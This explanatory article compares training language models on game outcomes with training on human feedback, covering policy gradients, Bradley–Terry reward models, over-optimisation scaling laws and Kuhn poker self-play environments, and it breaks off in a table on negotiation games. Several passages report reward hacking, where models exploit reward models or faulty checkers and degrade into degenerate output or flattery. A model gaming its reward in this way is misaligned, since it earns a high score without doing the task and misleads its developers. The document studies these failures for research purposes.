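# Training Language Models on Game Outcomes and on Human Feedback: Effects on Reasoning and Alignment

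## Background: two ways to reward a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it in the later stages of training and must choose where the score comes from. It can come from human judgement, in which case people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. It can also come from a fixed check by a program, such as whether a sum is right, whether code passes its tests or who won a game. The games are often tiny, such as tic-tac-toe or a version of poker with a three-card deck. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that models trained on simple games also score higher in mathematics.

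### From pretraining to reasoning traces

A language model starts as a neural network with random parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In pretraining, developers adjust these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't always do so by answering a question. After the words "What is the capital of France?" a base model may write "Paris", or it may write "What is the capital of Spain?", because the web contains many lists of quiz questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls next-token prediction a misaligned objective because it differs from what users want, which is a model that follows their instructions helpfully and safely.

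The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people or a stronger model write good answers to thousands of prompts and the base model learns to imitate them. The result is an instruction-tuned model, though most publicly available models with that label have also been trained with reinforcement learning. In experiments, a base model can gain a good deal just by learning to answer in the expected format, so a rise in its score is harder to interpret than the same rise in an instruction-tuned model that already answers in that format.

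Many recent models also write a reasoning trace before answering, in which they try steps, check them and sometimes backtrack. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to train this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then checked the answer and the presence of the tags, but not the content of the reasoning, so training favoured whatever kind of trace most often led to right answers.

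### The policy gradient

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gave a description of reinforcement learning that still fits: a learner observes an input, produces an output and receives a single number for how good the output was. With a language model the input is a prompt, which may be a question or a game position written out as text, and the output is the text that the model writes. Researchers call the model under training the policy, since it amounts to a rule that gives a probability to every possible output. In each training step the developer's software samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that the better outputs become more likely. The basic form of that shift fits on one line:

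$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the sampled output, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in them. The policy gives $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after $x$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. $R$ is the reward, the baseline $b$ is an estimate of the policy's average reward, and the difference $R-b$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a strength that depends on the advantage's size. The formula uses $\propto$ because it omits the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) derives this update and shows that the baseline reduces noise in training without changing the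 update's average direction, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output.

Suppose a policy answers the same mathematics question four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward, 0.25, serves as the baseline. Subtracting it from each reward gives the right answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1*, calculates advantages this way from 16 outputs per question, then divides each one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example above, this would change the advantages to about +1.73 and −0.58. Ouyang and colleagues used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy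 Optimization (PPO), which usually estimates the baseline with another neural network. Both algorithms limit how much a single update can change the policy.

The reward normally arrives once, at the end, after hundreds or thousands of tokens. The learner then has to work out which of its many actions deserve credit, which Tesauro called the temporal credit assignment problem. The simpler algorithms give every token in an output the same advantage, as Lambert explains, so a win in a game raises the probability of everything the model wrote, including a blunder on the second move. The updates begin to make the blunder less likely only over many games, as it turns up more often in losses than in wins. The same problem arises with rewards for games, mathematics answers and human preference when they come as one number per output.

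Developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and penalize the policy when its probabilities drift far from the copy's. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Lambert observes that the penalty has become less common as developers moved from human feedback to verifiable rewards, and that many training programs for reasoning now omit it. DeepSeek kept it, but gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from where it began.

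### Human preferences, fixed checks and games

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward $R$ is the output of a preference reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between answers. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs. They used the example answers for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. The rankings covered outputs from several models on a further 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained on them to predict which output the contractors would prefer. The last step needed no human labels. The policy answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO updated the policy using the scores. The policy was therefore trained on predictions of what a particular group of people would approve of. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits a model to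 the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values more broadly.

With verifiable rewards, a fixed check takes the place of the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on the later training stages of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and kept the objective of RLHF otherwise unchanged. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the two objectives in the same notation, which makes the substitution easy to see:

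$$\text{RLHF: } \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \qquad\qquad \text{RLVR: } \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the policy's outputs, $r(x,y)$ is the score from the preference reward model, and $\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}$ equals 1 if the output matches the known answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs a set of tests instead of comparing answers. For a game, a program follows the moves, uses the rules to determine when the game has ended and who won, and returns a number such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

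Games therefore belong with mathematics and code, and Bhaskar and colleagues list them there. Training on mathematics needs problems with known answers, whereas training on a game needs only the rules, because play produces new positions without limit. Someone still has to choose the game, program it and decide which moves are legal, so the human work shifts from labelling answers to writing environments. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study in which language models played simple games against themselves, therefore overstates a little when it presents such training as eliminating human supervision.

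The word "game" also covers several rather different kinds of training, and results from one kind do not automatically hold for another:

- In a two-player game the reward depends on an opponent. Liu and colleagues used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (the three-card version) and a simple negotiation game, all of them zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Here a copy of the policy can take the other side, which is what self-play means, and the opposition then grows stronger as the policy does.
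- A single-player game has no opponent, only an environment that changes with each move. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, collected more than 360 tasks of this sort, Snake among them, and drew each state as a grid of text characters. An episode in their standard tasks can run to 512 moves and has a total reward between −1 and +1.
- A logic puzzle posed in one piece, such as a Sudoku grid for which the model writes out the full solution, involves no sequence of moves and replies. As a training problem it is closer to a mathematics question with a known answer than to poker.

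These categories overlap, since some puzzles are played move by move and GlyphBench includes puzzles too. But a gain from training on Sudoku is not evidence that self-play helps, and papers on "games" are not always clear about which kind they cover.

### From TD-Gammon to DeepSeek-R1

Learning from wins is much older than language models. In the early 1990s, Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated the likely result of a backgammon position. It played both sides, starting with random moves, and adjusted its estimates towards the results. After 200,000 games of self-play with only the raw board as input, it played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features to the input. A later version, which also searched a short way ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill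 Robertie by one point.

DeepMind carried the idea further in Go. Its program AlphaGo had first trained on thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor of the same name that skipped that step, started from random play and combined its neural network with a search through possible moves. After three days of playing itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, by 100 games to 0. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero could each play only one game, so the question of whether their skill carried over to other work did not come up.

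Researchers turned to human preferences to train language models because fixed rules cannot score most of what people want from them, such as a good summary or a tactful email. They had first developed learning from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari video games, and then applied it to summarising text. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a wide range of instructions with a family of models called InstructGPT. Their contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later that year, and human preferences became the usual reward for language models.

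DeepSeek's work made rule-computed rewards prominent in January 2025. DeepSeek trained a base model without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding it only for giving correct answers and for using the right format. Accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, it had seen the models being trained exploit such reward models by getting high scores in unintended ways (reward hacking).

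The model that came out of this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the fuller version, DeepSeek-R1, the company added example conversations and reward models for helpfulness and safety, so preferences remained part of the training. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on the preference signal risked reward hacking. The preferences behind the helpfulness score came from an earlier DeepSeek model, which judged pairs of answers in place of people.

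### The open question

Unlike TD-Gammon, a language model uses the same parameters and the same kind of written reasoning to play a card game as to solve an algebra problem, so training on one can in principle change how it handles the other. Does rewarding a model for winning small games improve its reasoning on other tasks, and how does its effect on the model's behavior compare with that of RLHF?

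Liu and colleagues report reasoning gains of about ten percentage points, averaged over eight benchmarks, for two base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Five benchmarks recur in this research. MATH-500 and AIME contain competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MMLU-Pro has harder multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects. Reasoning Gym uses programs to generate new problems in categories such as algebra, geometry and graphs. Games are another of its categories, so part of a game-trained model's gain on this benchmark may come from problems similar to those it trained on.

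These gains may not extend to every task. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a collection of real user requests.

The two rewards differ most in how they shape a model's conduct. People who compare answers can mark down those that are made up or insulting, and InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text. But people can also reward a wrong answer for being agreeable. A game's result doesn't measure honesty, and in Kuhn poker a well-timed bluff raises the reward. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists side effects of outcome-based training: models decline to answer less often, their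 stated confidence matches their accuracy less well, and they drift from their instructions. Its evidence comes from mathematics, code and question answering, so these effects still need to be checked in models trained on games.

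## Choosing the reward: what a game result and a preference score each measure

A preference score predicts how people would judge an answer, whereas a game result records how one game ended. This difference affects how much the policy can learn from each number, how much the number costs to obtain, and how long a developer can train on it before it becomes misleading.

### From pairwise choices to a policy

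People choose between two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it for language models in a form equivalent to this:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

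The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $r$ is a hidden score for each answer, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.0 gives 73% and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%.

Nobody can observe $r$, so developers estimate it. They take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make this loss as small as possible:

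$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 1.0 adds 0.31 to the loss, while a pair it ranks incorrectly by the same gap adds 1.31.

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer was better. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the gap also doesn't measure how much better an answer is. If nine people in ten choose one answer over another, the gap is about 2.2, whether the rejected answer was slightly clumsy or dangerous.

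The policy then trains on the fitted scores minus the KL penalty, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, or reference policy:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The objective has an exact solution:

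$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for each prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy cannot affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

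If two answers' scores differ by 1.0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the solution multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^{1.0/0.5}$, or about 7.4. If these are the only two answers and the reference policy wrote the better one 20% of the time, the trained policy writes it 65% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the trained policy almost never writes the worse answer, even though the people whose judgments the score is based on preferred the better one only 73% of the time.

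The same multiplier applies to the reward model's mistakes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers that have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% under the reference policy and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature, and the third answer has enough of that feature to score highest. In samples from the reference policy, reward and quality would seem to rise together because the third answer is so rare. Suppose the third answer scores 0.1 higher than the first. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first answer stays about nine times as likely as the third, but with $\beta$ at 0.02, the third becomes six times as likely as the first.

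### One number at the end of a game

A two-player, zero-sum game needs no fitted reward model. Each player's only reward is the final result, $R_i\in\{+1,0,-1\}$, and the two players' rewards add up to zero. The result carries little information, one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes and about 1.6 bits if there are three. A policy that wins 95% of its games and loses the rest gets less than 0.3 bits per game on average, and that fraction of a bit has to guide the update for every token it wrote in the game. The result also leaves out the margin of victory, since a narrow win earns the same +1 as a crushing one.

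Like a game result, a human comparison of two answers carries at most one bit. Preferences have an advantage because the reward model pools thousands of comparisons into a function that can give any new answer a graded score. The simpler methods of training on games use each result once, on the game that produced it. TD-Gammon did pool its results, by training a network to estimate the chance of winning from each position.

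Luck further weakens the signal in some games. The program accurately identifies the winner of a hand of Kuhn poker, but a player with the lowest card can play correctly and still lose, so the result is a noisy measure of how well they played. Separating skill from luck requires averaging the results of many hands.

That average also depends on who sits across the table. For a policy $\pi$ and an opponent $\mu$, the expected reward is

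$$J(\pi,\mu)=P(\pi\text{ beats }\mu)-P(\mu\text{ beats }\pi)$$

A game result depends on the opponent as well as the player. A tic-tac-toe player that never makes a mistake scores 0 against an equally careful opponent and averages close to +1 against one that moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock scores +1 against one that always plays scissors and −1 against one that always plays paper, so these policies have no fixed order of strength. When a policy plays a copy of itself, its average score over both seats is 0 however good it becomes, so a developer has to test it against a different opponent to see progress.

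### Error, cost and range

| | Preference score | Game result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Disagreement among raters, plus the fitted model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers | None about who won, if the program is correct; luck blurs what a win shows about play |
| Cost per label | A person's time for each comparison; scoring a new answer afterwards is cheap | Almost nothing for the scoring, but the model has to write out a whole game |
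| Supply of data | Limited by raters and by realistic prompts | Vast in large games; Kuhn poker has only six possible deals |
| Heavy optimisation | True quality can stop rising, then fall | A win remains a win, but the skill may fit only that game or opponent |
| Qualities it can express | Anything raters notice, such as tone, clarity or tact | Only what changes the chance of winning |

How often a reward is wrong matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiable rewards. If a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at random with probability $\rho^-$, the average learning signal is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ and keeps its direction while that factor is positive. In one experiment cited in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards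 on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Errors that the policy can trigger are far more damaging. A checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%.

A preference reward model is vulnerable to this kind of damage because its mistakes depend on features the policy controls, such as the answer's length or confident tone. A program that reads moves in a fixed notation gives the policy less to exploit, though the policy can still exploit its bugs. Such a program also avoids a common fault of mathematics checkers, which is rejecting correct answers because of their format. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers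 on average, often for this reason.

Having an expert grade every training answer takes a lot of time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write 1,000-word stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment. Training directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. At ten minutes each, grading them would take one person about eight working years, so Ye and Benton used stronger language models in place of human experts. Reward models are used to avoid this work, but the policy then trains on an approximation of the expert's judgement.

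### What happens when the policy pushes hard on a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used models from the GPT-3 generation to measure how much quality is lost when a policy is optimised too far against an imperfect reward model. Asking people to regrade the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking the policy's score from the gold model.

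They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite, with no change to the policy's parameters. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

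The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at the start and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. Beyond that point, the trained policy is worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

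Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

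They also attribute most of the decline in the gold score to the policy producing answers of a kind that the proxy's training data did not cover. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that data, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimizing it would waste some effort but would never lower the gold score.

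The experiment defined the gold model's scores as correct, so it could not measure the additional error that arises when raters choose something other than what they want, as they do when they reward flattery.

Later work found the same pattern with other methods. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can rearrange the formula for $\pi^*$ and train the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods also over-optimise. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, the formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fit these methods too, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports over-optimisation in RLHF, direct training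 on pairs and best-of-$n$ selection.

Ye and Benton saw this effect in recent models within a few hundred training steps. Their proxy was a copy of the model being trained, prompted to grade answers. Training on this proxy, stopped at its best point, recovered only 8% of the improvement that expert scores gave in story writing and 39% in planning experiments. They then retrained the proxy on fresh expert feedback collected at intervals. This recovered about 80% of the improvement in story writing with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings, and all of it in planning experiments with 10 times fewer. A proxy trained on the expert's scores alone, without the written criticism, failed sooner.

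How far more data can postpone the peak is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons $M$ runs from 600 to 300,000. They derive a law for the best gain in true reward that a developer can get from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, and their experiments test its dependence on $M$:

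$$\text{gain}\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

When $K$ is much larger than $\log M$, moving the policy further doesn't increase the true reward and risks over-optimisation. When $K$ is much smaller, the developer has paid for comparisons that the policy doesn't use. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ law also held when the labels were noisy enough that a third of them differed from the gold model's ranking.

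The law implies steeply diminishing returns. Matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would require increasing the total to about 1.2 billion. A curve in plain $\log M$ fits the smallest proxy almost as well and would require 150 million, which is still far more than any team of raters could provide. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the law still needs to be tested in full reinforcement learning and with human raters.

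This decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour particular behaviour, and a developer can find those only by checking the trained policy's answers against fresh judgements.

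When the goal is to win, a game result measures it directly, unlike a preference score, which is a proxy. But people who train language models on tic-tac-toe want better reasoning, and winning is only a proxy for that. A model can keep winning more often after it has stopped improving on other tasks.

### Is preference a real reward?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues against preference rewards in *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post from August 2024, by imagining AlphaGo trained the way developers train chatbots. People would pick the Go position they liked better from each pair, a reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy expects this to fail because people's liking for a position doesn't measure whether it leads to a win, and because the program would soon find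 absurd positions that score well. Language models also find absurd outputs that score well, and Karpathy describes policies that end up answering many prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

The evidence on over-optimisation supports the claim about stopping but not the title, at least if the title is a claim about the algorithm, because the policy update is the same for both rewards. The rewards differ in how far a policy can be optimised against them before over-optimisation sets in. This difference is a matter of degree, since larger reward models, more comparisons and fresh labels all allow further optimisation.

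Karpathy also concedes that RLHF is useful, mainly because judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good poem about paperclips can still pick the best of several. Training on preferences can therefore make a model write better than its raters, as long as they can recognise the better writing.

Karpathy's 2024 claim that nobody had convincingly run actual reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale has also become outdated. By December 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) the "de facto new major stage" of training. RLVR still needs a task that a program can check, so how to reward a joke or a summary remains an open question.

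In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert approves or rejects an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that a policy trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate, which limits its performance. They want grounded rewards, which are based on what happens after the action, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it, rather than by judging the recipe.

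Silver and Sutton's argument for a ceiling holds when raters share a blind spot, because collecting more comparisons from people who all undervalue a good strategy only reinforces the mistake. When raters' errors are random, the argument is weaker than they suggest, because in the model of Aouad and colleagues the gain keeps growing with the number of comparisons, though very slowly.

Grounded signals also have faults. Silver and Sutton's candidates include profit, visits and likes, and a system can increase all of these without helping its users. They propose that a neural network choose and combine the signals to suit each user's goal, and be corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction. The reward is again learned and ultimately depends on human approval, but this approach needs less human data.

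Silver and Sutton's essay praises AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, but places board games in an earlier "era of simulation", whose agents did not move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. The essay therefore gives less support than that praise alone would to small games such as tic-tac-toe, where a win is grounded only in the rules of the game.

The usual reply to both arguments is that most of what people want from an assistant has no winning condition. Lambert says in the RLHF Book's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact reward. One of the lecture's examples is a backflip. People can say which of two attempts looks better, but few could write a formula to score them.

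Bhaskar and colleagues trained models on about 7,500 real user requests with a preference reward. On tests of chat and creative writing, these models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average than mathematics-trained models of similar size. But language models graded those tests, largely on the qualities that a preference reward already measures, so the margin is weak evidence that the answers were more accurate or served the user better.

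The range of tasks that a program can check is also growing. Karpathy's 2024 list of tasks without an objective reward included rewriting Java code in Python, which unit tests can now score at least in part. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) based the reward on the judgements of a language model that reasons before it compares answers. They first trained this judge on problems with verifiable verdicts. Policies trained on its judgements did better than policies trained with an ordinary reward model or a rule-based checker, in mathematics and physics as well as in following instructions. Such a judge still makes mistakes that a policy can exploit, so it narrows the gap between the two rewards but doesn't close it.

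The reply is strongest against game rewards. In mathematics or programming, the correct answer that earns the reward is often what the user wanted. Hardly anyone wants an assistant for playing Kuhn poker, so a game reward is worth choosing only if the training improves something besides the game.

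## Building the games and checking their rewards

Training a language model on a game requires a program that runs the game in text, controls what each player sees and turns the result into a numerical reward. Mistakes in that program become mistakes in the reward, and training then reinforces them.

### Kuhn poker as a program

Kuhn poker is small enough to describe completely. The deck has three cards: a king, a queen and a jack, in falling order. Each of the two players puts one chip into the pot. The program deals each player a private card and sets the third aside unseen. Starting with the first player, they take turns to pass, which adds nothing, or to bet one more chip. A player who passes after the other's bet gives up the pot. If both pass or both bet, the higher card wins. The betting can go only five ways:

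| Betting | Who takes the pot | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | Higher card | 1 chip |
| Pass, bet, pass | Second player | 1 chip |
| Pass, bet, bet | Higher card | 2 chips |
| Bet, pass | First player | 1 chip |
| Bet, bet | Higher card | 2 chips |

With six possible deals, there are 30 different hands. Each of the two players may have to act at two points in the betting and can hold any of three cards, so the game contains 12 different decisions.

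These rules come from the prompt in *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model with 4 billion parameters by self-play on three small games. The game program keeps the full state (both cards and the betting so far) but writes out only what the acting player may see. The prompt gives the rules, the player's seat and card, the betting history and the legal actions. It also includes an instruction to put the move between answer tags after reasoning.

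For training purposes the action is the whole reply $y$, reasoning included, and its probability given the observation $o$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid o)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid o,\,y_{<t})$$

The game program needs only the move from each reply, so a parser extracts it and checks that it is legal. The program then updates the state and prompts the other player. In self-play, the two players' prompts have to stay separate, because if the program copied a full reply into the opponent's prompt, the reasoning trace would reveal the first player's card.

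When the betting ends, Yuan and colleagues' program gives each player a reward equal to the chips won or lost, from −2 to +2. Using +1 for winning a single hand and −1 for losing it would change the game. Folding to a bet would then be penalized as much as matching the bet and losing, so a player could match every bet at no extra risk, and bluffing would stop working.

### Positions on a map

A map takes more text to describe than a Kuhn poker position, which fits in a sentence. GlyphBench, by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, presents its games as character grids, with a legend for the symbols and a status display for things like health and inventory. The model replies with a named action such as MOVE_RIGHT. The same random seed and actions always reproduce the same episode, so a researcher can replay a game and see where it went wrong.

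They tested this grid format on Craftax, a survival game in which the player sees a window of 9 by 11 cells. The game's original text version lists all 99 cells with their coordinates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.4% of the maximum reward with the grid, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the coordinate list. Each average covers only five episodes, but the grid also scored highest for the two other models they tried. The grid loses some detail because grass and path share a character and a creature hides the ground beneath it. In four other game environments, the grid raised the average score in 12 of 20 comparisons and lowered it in three.

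A low score can therefore mean that the model has trouble reading the board, and some of the improvement during training may come from learning to read it.

### What to look for in a game

Yuan and colleagues chose training games that exercise different skills. Tic-tac-toe calls for planning with the whole board in view, while Kuhn poker calls for decisions under uncertainty. Mini Hanabi is a cooperative card game with eight cards in two colours. Each player sees the partner's hand but not their own, and they share a point for every card they play in the right order, up to 4. They can give each other only a limited number of hints, so a player has to work out why the partner gave one. Yuan and colleagues kept a harder relative of each game for testing: Connect Four, a six-card poker game called Leduc Hold'em, and a larger version of Hanabi.

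They argue that training needs cooperative games as well as competitive ones, but their scores make this hard to judge. Training on tic-tac-toe alone raised the score in Mini Hanabi from 1.20 to 2.02 out of 4, and training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 1.80. A model trained on both games scored about 0.98, below the untrained model's 1.20. Nothing about the games explains why training on both would lower the score when training on either one raised it, so the results may vary a lot from one training run to the next.

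Longer games leave more room for planning, but the model has to write more text for each result, and the final reward has to cover more moves. They also use up more of the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Yuan and colleagues divided a context of 32,768 tokens by about 16 turns, which left 2,048 tokens for each reply. Single-player games don't need an opponent, but their difficulty doesn't rise with the model's skill unless the designer adds harder levels.

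### Cooperation and strict competition

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied the degree of competition within one negotiation game, Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only their own values for the items, which add up to at most 10 points. After exchanging messages, each privately submits a claim. If the claims together match the pool exactly, the players score their items, and otherwise both get zero. With $X$ and $Y$ as the two players' points, the rewards are

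$$R_1=X+\lambda Y,\qquad R_2=Y+\lambda X$$

If a deal is worth 6 points to one player and 4 to the other, their rewards are 6 and 4 when $\lambda=0$, 10 each when $\lambda=1$, and +2 and −2 when $\lambda=-1$, the setting that makes the game zero-sum.

The training was simpler than policy-gradient reinforcement learning. In each round, GPT-3.5 played itself 500 times, and Liao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. They ran up to ten rounds.

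| Before → after training | Shared total ($\lambda=1$) | Own points only ($\lambda=0$) |
|---|---|---|
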